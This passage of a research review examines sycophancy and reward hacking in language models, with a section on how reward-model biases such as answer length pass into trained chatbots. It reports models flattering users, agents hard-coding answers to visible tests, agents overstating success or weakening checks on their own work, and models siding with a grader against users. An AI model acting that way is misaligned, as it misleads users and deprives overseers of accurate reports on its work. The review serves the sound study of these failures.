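or zero if *m*₁ is no larger than *m*₀. In the worked example this comes to exactly 1 at every β, which cancels the reward for agreeing. The first model would then still wrongly agree 20% of the time, because the penalty prevents amplification and doesn't correct what the model did before. Among all the solutions that prevent amplification, this one stays closest to what ordinary RLHF would have produced, so in theory it gives up as little as possible of what the reward teaches.

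The practical difficulty is detecting agreement, because the training system has to recognise that a user's belief is false and that an answer endorses it, even if only by omission. A model trained to score well may also learn forms of agreement that the detector misses. Shapira and colleagues did not test their penalty, but they cite Papadatos and Freedman, who reduced sycophancy by subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward when picking the best of *N* answers.

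*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tests a related method on the problem Blank and colleagues found. During preference training, the method penalises the model for relying on its internal representation of sycophancy when comparing two answers. This reduced sycophancy in models with 7 to 32 billion weights, using the same preference data. Both methods change the training objective, which is necessary to fix a rewarded shortcut.

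Telling a trained model not to flatter is less dependable. In *SWAY*, Bhalla and Gligorić (2026) found that this instruction reduced sycophancy moderately but sometimes increased it. Sycophancy fell close to zero when models were asked to consider what they would answer if the user had suggested the opposite.

### The GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. By the company's account, the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

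OpenAI's explanation, quoted by Willison (2025), was that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. According to The Decoder (2025), the company also said that users' "thumbs up" clicks had too much influence on training. People who click that button are rating answers to their own prompts, and Shapira and colleagues expect this arrangement to produce the most sycophancy.

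OpenAI had not intended this. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, pointed out to Fortune (2025) that its written specification for model behaviour has a section on avoiding sycophancy. The training signal evidently had more effect than the document. The training signal may not have been the only cause, though, because a hacker who claimed to have extracted ChatGPT's hidden instructions reported that they differed before and after the withdrawal.

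The company promised to refine its training methods and explicitly steer the model away from sycophancy. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026) cites a later document that describes the withdrawal and a reward signal aimed specifically at sycophancy.

### Which stage of training is responsible?

The GPT-4o episode suggests that approval ratings can make a chatbot more sycophantic, but it doesn't show where most sycophancy comes from. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three open models, SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, after each stage of training. Their three tests measured whether a model gives up a correct answer under pressure, whether it shares a user's opinions, and whether it validates people who ask for personal advice.

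Before preference training, when the models had only learned to predict text and imitate example answers, their sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they would be afterward. Preference training raised the score in four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. Imitating example answers had the largest single effect on the personal-advice test. For instance, it raised Tülu 3's score from 48% to 75%, and the score was 74% after preference training.

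Approval ratings may still have had an indirect effect. Many of the example answers came from other chatbots that had already been trained on preferences. A model that imitates a flattering chatbot can learn to flatter without being trained on ratings itself. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they could not measure this influence. The three models are also small, with 3 to 8 billion weights.

Yao and colleagues think researchers disagree partly because they use one word for two behaviours. They tested 13 versions of open models, from base models to finished chatbots, on multiple-choice questions. In one test, a claim such as "I think the answer is B" came before the question. Every base model already moved towards the claimed answer, and gave more weight to a professor than to a stranger who is usually wrong. In the other test, the user objected after the model had answered correctly.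 Base models mostly kept their answers, but every later version gave in more often than its base model.

This fits the early evidence from Perez and colleagues, who found that base models tended to agree with a user's opinion stated in the prompt. But it conflicts with one result from Yang and colleagues, whose base models gave up correct answers in 59% to 78% of cases, more often than the finished versions of the same models. Their users argued back with increasingly elaborate reasons and citations, while Yao and colleagues' users only said they thought the answer was wrong. A base model may well treat an argument as evidence but ignore a bare objection.

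### Do larger models flatter less?

Several recent studies have found that larger models are less sycophantic, contrary to Perez and colleagues. The most thorough, *Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models* (De Marez, De Bruyne and Daelemans, 2026), tested 56 models with 0.3 to 32 billion weights on factual questions they otherwise answered correctly. Each prompt included the right answer, a plausible wrong one, and a sentence endorsing the wrong one. Models switched to the wrong answer 55% of the time when that sentence cited an expert, and 17% of the time when it came from a user who was very unsure.

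Larger models switched answers less under pressure if they had been trained to follow instructions, but size made little difference among base models. De Marez and colleagues explain this by separating how strongly a model prefers the truth before any pressure from how far the pressure moves it. A model switches only if that shift is larger than its initial preference. Larger models of both kinds preferred the truth more strongly, but pressure moved them less only if they were instruction-trained.

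*Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) also found that larger models changed their answers less often in response to a user's wrong opinion. But when they did give up a correct answer, they tended to be more confident in the wrong one than smaller models were.

The strongest correlation comes from *SycoPhantasy* (Shah, Mishra and Silpasuwanchai, 2026), which measured a different behavior. In this study, six small vision-language models, which take both images and text as input, scored how well 173,810 generated portraits matched written descriptions of fantasy characters. A score counted as sycophantic if it was at least 70 out of 100 but the model's explanation mentioned little of what the description contained. The rate of sycophantic scores fell from 22.3% for a model with 450 million weights to 6.0% for one with 7 billion, and its correlation with the logarithm of model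 size was −0.96.

The larger models in that study justified their scores better, but the study doesn't show that they flattered people less, because no user expressed an opinion or asked for praise. The six models also came from six developers, so it's hard to separate the effect of size from that of training. On a second measure, the gap between a model's score and the evidence it cited, the correlation was weaker (−0.74) and could have been due to chance.

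By contrast, Blank and colleagues found that larger models often gave in more when users objected to a correct answer. The test used only questions that every model had answered correctly, so missing knowledge does not explain the difference. A very small model may keep its answer because it makes little use of the objection, just as a small model can avoid a distractor by failing to detect it.

Much of this disagreement comes from the choice of measure. Firm knowledge helps a model resist a user's claim that comes with the question, but it can stop helping when the claim comes after the model has answered. In Yao and colleagues' tests, finished chatbots followed "I think the answer is X" on 12% to 52% of the questions they knew when the user said it alongside the question, and on 61% to 100% when the user said it in reply to their answer. When the user named an alternative, three of the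 five chatbots gave up even their firmest answers every time (OLMo 2) or nearly every time (Llama 3.1 and Mistral). Results for a single model can also differ widely between tests. Preference training raised OLMo 3's rate by 20 percentage points in Blank and colleagues' test, but by only about 3 in the test of factual pressure that Yang and colleagues used.

Training choices also matter among models of similar size. Yao and colleagues tested chatbots with 7 or 8 billion weights, and one of them, Qwen2.5, gave up only about a quarter of its firmest answers when a user named an alternative. Preference training made OLMo 3 more likely to give in to objections, but it made Tülu 3 slightly less likely to do so in all three studies that tested it. Swapping the labels on OLMo 3's training pairs changed the rate at which it gave in from 35% to 0.6%, a far larger effect than any reported in these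 studies for size alone.

Making a model larger probably helps most on factual questions. A larger model is more likely to have learned a country's capital and to give the right answer a much higher probability than the alternatives, so mild pressure from a user is less likely to change its answer. Factual knowledge helps less when someone asks whether their poem is good or whether they were right to quit their job, because praise may still earn more approval than a frank answer.

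Recent tests of this kind of agreement show little sign of progress. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) compared chatbots by release date and found that every one gave people more considerations for their position than against it. The trend since 2024 is slightly upward but not statistically significant. Models became far more capable over that period, so greater capability did not reliably remove the tendency. However, developers were also changing the rewards used in training, so the trend doesn't isolate the effect of capability. Efforts to discourage flattery may have offset an increase from other causes.

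## Are more capable models better at exploiting a flawed reward?

A more capable model can find more ways to score well without doing the intended task, but it can also do more tasks properly. It helps to separate the model's ability to find an exploit from its tendency to use one, and both from the resulting gap between measured and real success.

Suppose a model completes a task honestly with probability *h*. If it can't, it finds an exploit with probability *f* and then uses the exploit with probability *u*. Its real success rate is *h*, and the gap between measured and real success is

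(1 − *h*) × *f* × *u*

The figures below are invented. They keep the inclination *u* at 50% and change only the task and what the model can do.

| Model and task | Honest success (*h*) | Finds an exploit (*f*) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak model | 20% | 10% | 4 points |
| Average model | 50% | 60% | 15 points |
| Strong model | 95% | 90% | 2 points |
| Strong model, harder task | 30% | 90% | 32 points |

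The gap widens and then narrows as the model improves. It widens again when the strong model gets harder tasks, although its inclination to exploit the reward hasn't changed.

This calculation assumes that the model cheats only when it can't do the task properly. That makes sense if honest work can earn full marks, as when a correct program passes every test. Cheating can then only match honest work, so it is an undetermined shortcut. But if cheating scores higher than any honest work, as flattery does when raters prefer it, it is a rewarded shortcut, and being able to do the task properly does not make the model less likely to cheat.

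### Stopping a car to speed up traffic

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) ran an early systematic test. They trained reinforcement learning agents in four simulations: road traffic, a city's response to COVID, the Atari game Riverraid, and insulin dosing for a patient with diabetes. They wrote nine flawed proxies for the true rewards. Some gave the right goals the wrong weights, some replaced a goal with a different measure of it, and one measured traffic on only part of the road.

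The researchers varied four things that can make an agent more powerful: the size of its network, the length of its training, the precision of its actions and the quality of its observations. They tested network size most thoroughly, with the largest networks 100 to 10,000 times the size of the smallest. Larger networks generally earned more proxy reward, but the true reward fell for five of the nine proxies. For four of those five, the drop was sudden and came at a certain network size.

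In one traffic simulation, the designers wanted short journeys, but the proxy rewarded high average speed. Small networks learned to merge their car onto a highway, which slowed the other cars slightly. Larger networks stopped the car on the ramp. The many cars already on the highway no longer had to slow down, so average speed rose. Average journey time also rose, because the stopped car never finished its journey. Stopping is a rewarded shortcut that only the larger networks found, and a developer who had tested only small networks would have had little warning of it.

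The results for the other three measures of power are weaker evidence. Pan and colleagues illustrate each in a single simulation. In two of these simulations, agents with more precise actions or better observations earned less true reward but about the same proxy reward, so they did not clearly become better at maximising the proxy.

What counts as exploitation also depends on what the designers include in the true reward. In the COVID simulation, the larger network imposed restrictions earlier and kept both intensive-care use and average restrictions low. This counted as a failure because the true reward included a political penalty for acting before the public could see a crisis.

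A flawed proxy can also be harmless. In the game Riverraid, one proxy rewarded staying alive while shooting as little as possible, though the true reward was the score. Larger networks flew better, survived longer and scored more points, although some agents found a bug that froze the plane.

### Making the grader larger

Pan and colleagues used hand-written rewards. In RLHF the grader is a trained model, so developers can scale up the grader as well as the model it grades. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) tested the effect of scaling each.

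Collecting enough human ratings would have been too expensive, so the team used a reward model with 6 billion weights instead and treated its scores as the true scores. They trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion weights, on 100,000 pairs of answers that the large model had labelled. They then optimised a language model against the smaller reward models. As optimisation continued, the true score rose at first and then fell, a pattern known as over-optimisation.

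For reinforcement learning, the true score closely followed

*d* × (α − β × ln *d*)

where *d* measures how far the model's answers have moved from those of the starting model (it is the square root of a standard measure called the KL divergence). The constant α sets the early gains, and β sets how quickly over-optimisation erodes them. The score peaks at ln *d* = α/β − 1. If α is 1 and β is 0.5, the peak comes at a distance of 2.7 and a score of 1.36. If β falls to 0.4, the peak moves out to 4.5 and rises to 1.79.

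Larger reward models led to better true scores. Since α hardly depended on their size, the improvement came from a smaller β, which means that developers could optimise for longer before the true score fell. More comparisons also helped. With fewer than about 2,000, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Collecting four times as many comparisons helped substantially, but training four times on the same ones did not.

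Enlarging the graded model had much less effect on over-optimisation. Of two language models, with 1.2 billion and 6 billion weights, the larger gave better answers from the start and gained less from optimisation. However, the true scores of both models peaked at almost the same distance, and the gap between the true score and the score from the small reward model was nearly the same for both. This is evidence that a larger model is not automatically better at exploiting a flawed reward, though it comes from only two sizes.

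The experiment could not include mistakes by the raters, because the large reward model's scores were correct by definition. The small reward models were imperfect copies of it, and a closer fit would remove their errors. If human raters prefer flattery, a larger reward model should learn that preference more accurately, as the theorems on sycophancy imply. A larger reward model can therefore reduce the errors it adds, but not those already in the ratings.

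*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits methods that learn from preference pairs without a separate reward model. In its experiments, smaller models relied more on simple features such as answer length. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues did not find a comparable formula for the number of ratings, so a developer can't use their results to predict how much over-optimisation more ratings would prevent.

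### Coding agents and hidden tests

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that write whole programs, from a small file parser to an operating system kernel. In each of 30 tasks, the agent receives a written specification and visible tests that check features one at a time. Hidden tests check the same features in combination. For a database, the visible tests might check joining tables and grouping rows separately, and a hidden test might require both in one query.

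Zhao and colleagues define the reward hacking gap as the pass rate on visible tests minus the pass rate on hidden ones. Every model passed nearly all the visible tests, but stronger models passed more of the hidden ones, so their gaps were smaller.

This gap counts a good deal of incompetence as hacking. As Zhao and colleagues argue, the specification requires the combinations, so a program that followed it would pass both sets of tests. But a program can also fail the hidden tests because the agent tried to follow the specification and couldn't. Combining features is harder than building them separately, so an honest but mediocre programmer would have a gap too. That part of the gap would shrink as models improved, even if their inclination to cheat stayed the same.

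Two of the study's results support this reading. When the researchers inspected the programs, they found few deliberate exploits. Most of the failing programs had features that worked alone but not together, or mishandled unusual cases. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones.

SpecBench also added combinations to the visible tests. If agents had neglected combinations only because handling them earned nothing, this should have closed the gap. On the database task, the gap fell from 35 points to 9. But on the C compiler task it grew by 25 points, and on several others it barely changed, which suggests that the agents lacked the skill. SpecBench is therefore good evidence that stronger agents write programs that work better, but weak evidence that they are less inclined to cheat.

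Stronger models can still have large gaps. Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6, had gaps of roughly 43 to 48 points. The 90th-percentile gap also grew by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in the length of the reference program, although length explained only about a fifth of the variation.

The clearest case of cheating shows the effect of optimization pressure. An agent asked to write a C compiler wrote a real one that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. Later in the same run, it produced a program that looked up stored answers to the visible tests, which passed 97% of those tests and none of the hidden ones. The search program running the agent kept whichever version did best on the visible tests, so it selected the second program. More rounds of search did not reliably reduce the gap between visible and hidden scores, and often made the worst cases worse,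 though the model stayed the same.

Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, better distinguish cheating from incompetence. They planted exploits, such as a hidden file containing the solution, in 21 text games and used software to detect when a model used one. On average, the twelve models tested cheated in 17.2% of runs, each consisting of three games in a row.

The games also measure capability, by how often a model wins without cheating. Across the twelve models, the correlation between this honest win rate and the cheating rate is only about 0.33, and it drops to 0.08 without the weakest model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest honest win rate, 58.3%, and cheated in 9.5% of runs, while GLM-5.1 won nearly as often, 56.9%, and cheated in 25.9%. Each model played only five runs of each game, so small differences mean little.

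Most models cheated more often when the researchers made the games harder by allowing fewer guesses in the word game Wordle or adding disks to the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. This fits the idea that models cheat when they are stuck. A stronger model may therefore cheat less on today's tasks but just as much on the harder ones people later give it.

### Better rewards and larger models together

A model can also learn a flawed rule that applies to easy tasks. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer harmless questions about images and refuse dangerous ones. One reward checked only the structure of the output and strongly favoured refusals. A better reward also looked for keywords from a reference answer.

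A much larger model then judged whether each answer was reward hacking. The table shows the share of answers it classed as hacking when the questions were clearly harmless or clearly dangerous.

| Model size | Reward for structure only | Reward that also checks the answer |
|---|---|---|
| 2 billion weights | 42.6% | 25.5% |
| 4 billion | 33.2% | 16.6% |
| 8 billion | 19.1% | 14.5% |
| 32 billion | 18.3% | 11.9% |

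Both larger size and the better reward reduced hacking, but neither eliminated it. Under the first reward, increasing size beyond 8 billion weights barely reduced hacking further. The judge also compared each answer with what the model had written before reinforcement learning. At 32 billion weights, 54.9% of answers had become worse under the first reward and 26.4% under the better one. The largest model's low hacking rate therefore leaves out a lot of harm that the judge did not class as hacking.

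The decline in the first column is surprising, because refusing too often looks like a rewarded shortcut. It may have occurred because the larger models fit the reward less closely. They may have started with better behavior, and the same amount of training may have changed it less. Comparing the models at equal reward would help test this.

The training algorithm also affected the result. In a separate test, the researchers gave a large reward for one exact refusal phrase and a penalty for everything else. With DAPO, hacking fell from 67.2% at 2 billion weights to 45.5% at 8 billion. With RLOO, it stayed at 67% to 68%. These figures all come from one family of models, which also includes the judge.

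Adding more checks to a reward can increase hacking. A third reward gave extra credit for mentioning things visible in the image, again checked by keyword. Hacking was higher than under the second reward at every model size, since a model could get the credit by mentioning objects without using them in its reasoning. In a different task, where a model judged the visual evidence instead of a keyword check, the extra credit reduced hacking from 10.0% to 8.5%.

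### Knowing an exploit and using it

*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, by Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), reports the opposite trend with size. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder models on programming problems, using flawed tests with three loopholes. They counted a program as a hack if it scored at least 80% on the flawed tests and less than 10% on the full ones. By the end of training, the hack rate was 8% for a model with 1.5 billion weights, 48% for one with 7 billion and 65% for one with 14 billion.

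Beigi and colleagues describe this as a threshold, but three model sizes are too few to distinguish a threshold from a steady rise. The largest model also had only 14 billion weights, so the comparison doesn't show whether a much stronger model would hack less because it could solve more of the problems.

The 14-billion-weight model's score on the full tests rose to 0.49 by about step 100 of training, then fell to 0.12 as its score on the flawed tests climbed to 0.86. It had evidently started using hacks even on some problems for which it could already write genuine solutions. The reward gave partial credit, so a genuine program that passed half the tests scored less than a hack that passed them all. A loophole like this earns more reward than genuine attempts until the model can write perfect programs.

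The team also tested whether the model could recognize and explain exploits, separately from whether it used them. They showed it programs that cheated and asked whether each was correct, whether a limited test would accept it, and why. The model first answered all three questions well for more than 35% of the programs about 40 steps before hacking became frequent.

Changing the reward then affected the model's use of the exploits much more than its knowledge of them. At around step 180, when the hack rate was 40%, the researchers replaced the flawed tests with the full ones. The hack rate fell to 6% within 20 steps and later to 3%, but the model could still explain the exploits about as well as before. When the researchers brought the flawed tests back after 80 steps, hacking became frequent again within 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time.

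Other researchers had trouble getting models to hack at all. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit. Reinforcement learning on Qwen 3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters produced very little hacking unless the models were prompted to hack. Some of the apparent hacks were honest attempts with bugs that the flawed tests had missed.

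The group then trained models on examples of 13 types of exploit and tested them on the other 13. When asked to look for exploits, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B each found about 35% of them. Without being asked, GPT-OSS still exploited about 25% of the problems, but Qwen exploited fewer than 5%. The larger model was therefore about as able to find exploits as the smaller one, but much less likely to use them unprompted.

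EleutherAI's difficulty may reflect its choice of models and exploits. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* reports that researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute got consistent reward hacking from Olmo-3 and GPT-OSS models. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* also found that models often learned to exploit loopholes without instructions to do so. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that a model sometimes tries, so an obscure loophole may go unused for a long time. Researchers got around this in *qwen3-8b-djinnsdf-dolci*, a later model for research on EleutherAI's problems, by first training Qwen3-8B on about 73,000 documents about reward hacking.

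### One procedure applied to four flaws

Most studies examine a single flaw, which makes it hard to compare the effect of scale on different kinds of shortcut. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani, 2026) applied the same procedures to several flaws. Consistency training encourages a model to agree with itself. In a typical version, the model writes several answers, a scoring rule picks one, and the model trains on it, so nobody has to supply a correct answer.

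The researchers first gave models one of four flaws through fine-tuning:

- **Reward hacking:** gaming the way someone scores a task.
- **Spurious correlation:** judging a restaurant review positive because it mentions "ambiance".
- **Sycophancy:** confirming a user's wrong answer to a maths problem.
- **Emergent misalignment:** broadly harmful behaviour that appears after narrow training, here on risky financial advice.

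They then applied five versions of consistency training and measured how much more or less often each flaw appeared.

| Flaw | Average change, models with 7 to 20 billion weights | Average change, 70 billion weights | Runs that reduced the flaw at 70 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | −9.1 points | +23.0 points | 0 of 10 |
| Spurious correlation | −0.3 points | −25.5 points | 9 of 10 |
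| Sycophancy | +4.2 points | +8.2 points | 4 of 10 |
| Emergent misalignment | −1.8 points | −22.2 points | 10 of 10 |

At 70 billion weights, the results are consistent with scale curing incidental shortcuts and strengthening rewarded ones. The spurious correlation faded, sycophancy persisted and reward hacking grew. Africa and Mani suggest that larger models may carry out reward hacking more coherently, so that training a model on its own answers reinforces the behaviour.

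This pattern is too uncertain to rely on. The ten runs per flaw come from five methods applied to two closely related models, with one random seed each. The 70-billion-weight models also got 20 passes through the training data, while most of the smaller ones got 3 to 10, so size was not the only difference. Among the smaller models the pattern was different, and reward hacking was the flaw that fell most.

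The flaws also differ from flaws that arise naturally. The models learned reward hacking by imitating examples, without any reward. The mention of "ambiance" matched the sentiment of every training review, which makes it an undetermined shortcut rather than an incidental one. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how well habits persist when a model trains on its own answers than of whether a flawed reward would have produced them.

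### Siding with the grader

A model can exploit one loophole after another without aiming for a high score in general, but it can also learn to work out what the grader rewards and do that. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls the second tendency reward-seeking. It is hard to detect because, whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour, a reward-seeking model acts the same as one that does what its developers intend.

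The researchers changed what two copies of a model believed about the grader by training them on different sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise.

The team used two versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. The later version broke its promise 87% of the time when the documents indicated that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% when they indicated that it rewarded honesty. For the earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The effect of the model's belief about the grader grew from 16 to 78 percentage points.

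A similar trend appeared in harmless choices of coding style, such as which quotation marks to use. Across 14 coding tests, later versions from the training run increasingly sided with the grader against users or developers. When the documents described a conflict between two parties other than the grader, the models' choices changed comparatively little during training. This suggests that the later versions had not just become more responsive to documents in general.

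The growth came from more reinforcement learning on the same model, so it reflects optimization pressure and whatever skills the training added, not model size. It also doesn't show how the finished o3 behaves, since OpenAI's released models go through safety training.

Reward-seeking is an undetermined shortcut wherever the grader rewards what the designers want, just as "go right" was in CoinRun. Moving the coin worked in CoinRun because it made "go right" score worse. New training examples may not correct reward-seeking in the same way, because each one also comes with a grader, and a model that correctly predicts what the grader rewards will score well. If the grader makes a mistake, reward-seeking scores higher than the intended behaviour and becomes a rewarded shortcut.

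More varied training may even favour reward-seeking, because a strategy that works across many tasks has more chances to earn reward. Suppose a developer spreads 10,000 training attempts evenly over 100 kinds of task. A trick that works on only one kind has 100 chances to earn reward, but a habit of working out what the grader rewards has 10,000. If all the attempts were at one kind of task, the trick and the habit would have equal chances, and training might favour the trick because it is simpler.

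In the toy model in *Physics of RL*, reasoning about reward can start out very rare and still dominate by the end of training if the data is varied enough. The rarer it is at the start, the more variety it needs. A comment on *Physics of RL* adds that this happens only if what the model learns on one task carries over to others. If the model has to learn to read each grader separately, the advantage disappears. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues similarly, without the mathematics, that training reinforces a widely applicable way of thinking in more situations than a narrow one. Varied data, a standard remedy for incidental shortcuts, could therefore strengthen this rewarded shortcut.

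### How often do current models cheat?

In *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Rogero (2026) collects recent rates of reward hacking from evaluators and developers. The evaluator METR found that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to hack the reward in about 80% of attempts at an early version of MirrorCode, a coding benchmark. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, had a model review 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 Max at SWE-bench Pro, another coding benchmark. The reviewing model judged that 63% of the successful attempts had retrieved a known solution instead of working one out. METR also reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model it had tested on its main set of software tasks.

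These percentages are not comparable because one counts attempts to cheat, another counts successes that involved copying, and the tasks differ in how easy they are to exploit. Attempts can also fail. Anthropic documented 18 attempts by Claude Opus 4.6 to recover a benchmark's answer key, of which only two succeeded. A stronger model that tried as often would presumably succeed more often.

Telling a model not to cheat has limited effect. In a 2025 METR test that Rogero reproduces, the rate of reward hacking was 80% with the original prompt, 80% with a request not to cheat and 70% with a request not to reward hack. The rate rose to 95% with a request to use only the methods that the task's designer had probably intended. In the text games of Roth and colleagues, forbidding hacks reduced them, but not to zero.

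Rogero finds mixed evidence on whether more capable models hack more often. Cursor found that they generally do, except among GPT models. *ImpossibleBench*, which gives models coding tests that they can pass only by cheating, found the same pattern, except among Claude models. SpecBench found that more capable models hack less often, though its measure also counts honest failures. The exceptions suggest that developers' training choices affect a model's inclination to cheat, whatever its ability.

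Training can also change that inclination in models of the same size. Zhao and colleagues cite a benchmark by Thaman in which reinforcement learning after pre-training raised the rate of exploits from 0.6% to 13.9%. Thaman also found that models that don't cheat on standard tasks may cheat on harder versions.

There is more consistent evidence that exploits become more sophisticated. Rogero describes a progression from simple game-playing programs that found high-scoring behaviour more or less by accident to agents that plan several steps and reason explicitly about the grader. Agents have also caused harm outside their tests. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examines one case, in which OpenAI agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face.

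Benchmarks that invite cheating probably overstate how often models cheat in ordinary use. According to Rogero, the research organisation Transluce examined real conversations between programmers and coding agents for cases where the agent overstated its success or weakened checks on its work. It found high rates of both, but rated only about 2% of cases as severe.

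## Can an incidental error turn into a rewarded one?

An incidental error can become a rewarded one, mainly through the reward model. A reward model is a classifier that predicts which of two answers people preferred. It can learn to favor longer answers, much as an image classifier can learn to use grass as a sign of a cow. At that stage the error may be incidental, and a closer fit to the human comparisons might remove it. But the reward model's scores then become a chatbot's training objective, and a chatbot that fits them perfectly will write longer answers because length earns reward.

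### How length took over

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, followed length bias through both stages by training reward models on three collections of comparisons and using each reward model to train a chatbot with 7 billion weights. One collection, WebGPT, contains about 19,600 human comparisons of long answers to questions. People preferred the longer answer only slightly more than half the time, yet the scores of the reward model trained on it correlated with length at 0.72.

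Reinforcement learning on those scores raised the chatbot's average answer from 100 to 230 tokens. To measure how much of the higher reward came from length, the researchers compared answers of similar length from before and after training, and found that only 2% of the reward gain remained. The share was 27% for a collection of conversations and 53% for technical questions, where the chatbot's answers were already close to the maximum length before training.

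They then replaced the reward model with a formula that scored only length. Language models standing in for human raters preferred the resulting answers to the original chatbot's 56% of the time, compared with 58% for answers from a chatbot trained with the real reward model. A preference for long answers among these stand-ins could explain only part of this result, because the formula produced answers averaging just 118 tokens, while picking the longest of eight answers from the original chatbot gave 141 tokens and a win rate of 48%. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty for drifting from the starting model ruled out padding and repetition, so the chatbot had to become more descriptive to gain length. If so, length is partly a sign of something people want.

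This makes the first stage hard to classify. If raters like long answers for their own sake, even a perfectly fitted reward model would score them somewhat higher. But it would presumably also rely on much else, and this one apparently didn't. When the team balanced the WebGPT data so that longer answers no longer won more often, the correlation with length disappeared, but the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing. So at least the dominance of length looks incidental. The chatbot earns the same reward whether or not that dominance is incidental.

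### Biases in newer reward models

Developers have known about length bias for years, and some have selected their training data to remove it. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models, four of them at or near the top of a public ranking. On school maths problems, it compared a wrong answer with a correct answer of about the same length, and with a correct answer nearly three times as long. A reward model without length bias would prefer the correct answer equally often in both comparisons. The oldest of the five favoured the longer correct answers. Several newer ones had the opposite bias, and sometimes preferred a short wrong answer to a long correct one.

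All five also penalized hedging. Putting "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of a correct answer lowered their accuracy by an average of 22.6%. The order of a question's options also affected the scores.

Fein and colleagues tried to remove each bias without retraining. For length, they recorded a reward model's internal activity on long and short versions of the same answers and took the average difference, which gives a direction in that activity. They then removed the part of the activity along that direction before the model computed its score. The method reduced the length and hedging biases in all the models and the position bias in three of them. Average accuracy on a general test of reward models hardly changed, falling from 70.1% to 69.3% after the length correction.

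The method did not work for sycophancy. Reward models preferred a user's wrong suggestion on 24% to 63% of the questions they otherwise got right, depending on the model. Deleting a single direction could not reduce this without also reducing agreement with users who were right, or causing some other harm. The team had no simple correction for style either. Every reward model scored text slightly higher or lower when it resembled the writing of particular language models.

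How well this method removes a bias depends on how the reward model represents the bias internally, not on whether the human comparisons favour it. The biases it removes therefore shouldn't be equated with incidental shortcuts, or the rest with rewarded ones. For example, the correction for hedging works well even though raters may sincerely dislike hedging.

Of two similar reward models among the five, the larger showed less of one of these biases. Both came from the same developer, had the same training recipe and started from language models of the same family. The one with 0.6 billion weights sided with a mistaken user 43% of the time, and the one with 8 billion did so 24% of the time. *HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) gives a more mixed picture of the effect of size. It pairs a good answer with a version that has one planted flaw, such as a missing caveat or an invented authority.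 In the legal and policy questions, which make up over half of the test, the two versions had almost the same length, so a model could not use length to detect the flaw.

Eight reward models with 0.6 to 20 billion weights chose the good answer in 67.5% to 84.1% of pairs. The largest scored 79.9%, behind one model with 8 billion weights and another with 3 billion. The models also differ in training, so the effect of size is clearer in the two from a single family, where the average rose from 70.0% at 1.8 billion weights to 79.9% at 20 billion. But the larger of the two was worse at rejecting fake or unsupported authority, choosing the good answer in 83.8% of those pairs, against 89.9% for the smaller. One model with 3 billion weights chose the good answer just 21% of the time when the other version's only flaw was missing caveats.

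In *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025) deliberately added irrelevant patterns to 10% or 90% of the training data for models with 3, 8 and 70 billion weights. More contamination often lowered accuracy but sometimes raised it, and the results were inconclusive on whether larger models had an advantage.

### When a correction moves the bias

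A reward model can pass a test for length bias and still transmit the bias to models trained with it. One published correction estimates how scores rise with length across all prompts and subtracts the trend. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, applied it to five reward models on a set of general user requests. The correction appeared to work, as the average absolute correlation between length and score fell from 0.316 to 0.037.

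They then used the corrected scores for best-of-*N* selection, which compares only answers to the same prompt. Within prompts, the four newer reward models now favoured shorter answers, and three of them had a stronger length bias than before. On maths problems, all five models now favoured longer answers, and for one of them the accuracy of the selected answers fell by 3.6 percentage points.

Suppose half the requests are for recipes, which need long answers and happen to score well, and half are for single facts, which need short answers and score less well. Length has no effect on the score among answers to the same request. Long answers still score higher across the whole collection, so a correction fitted to all of it subtracts points for length everywhere. This removes the overall correlation, but the longer of two recipes now loses more points than the shorter one for no reason.

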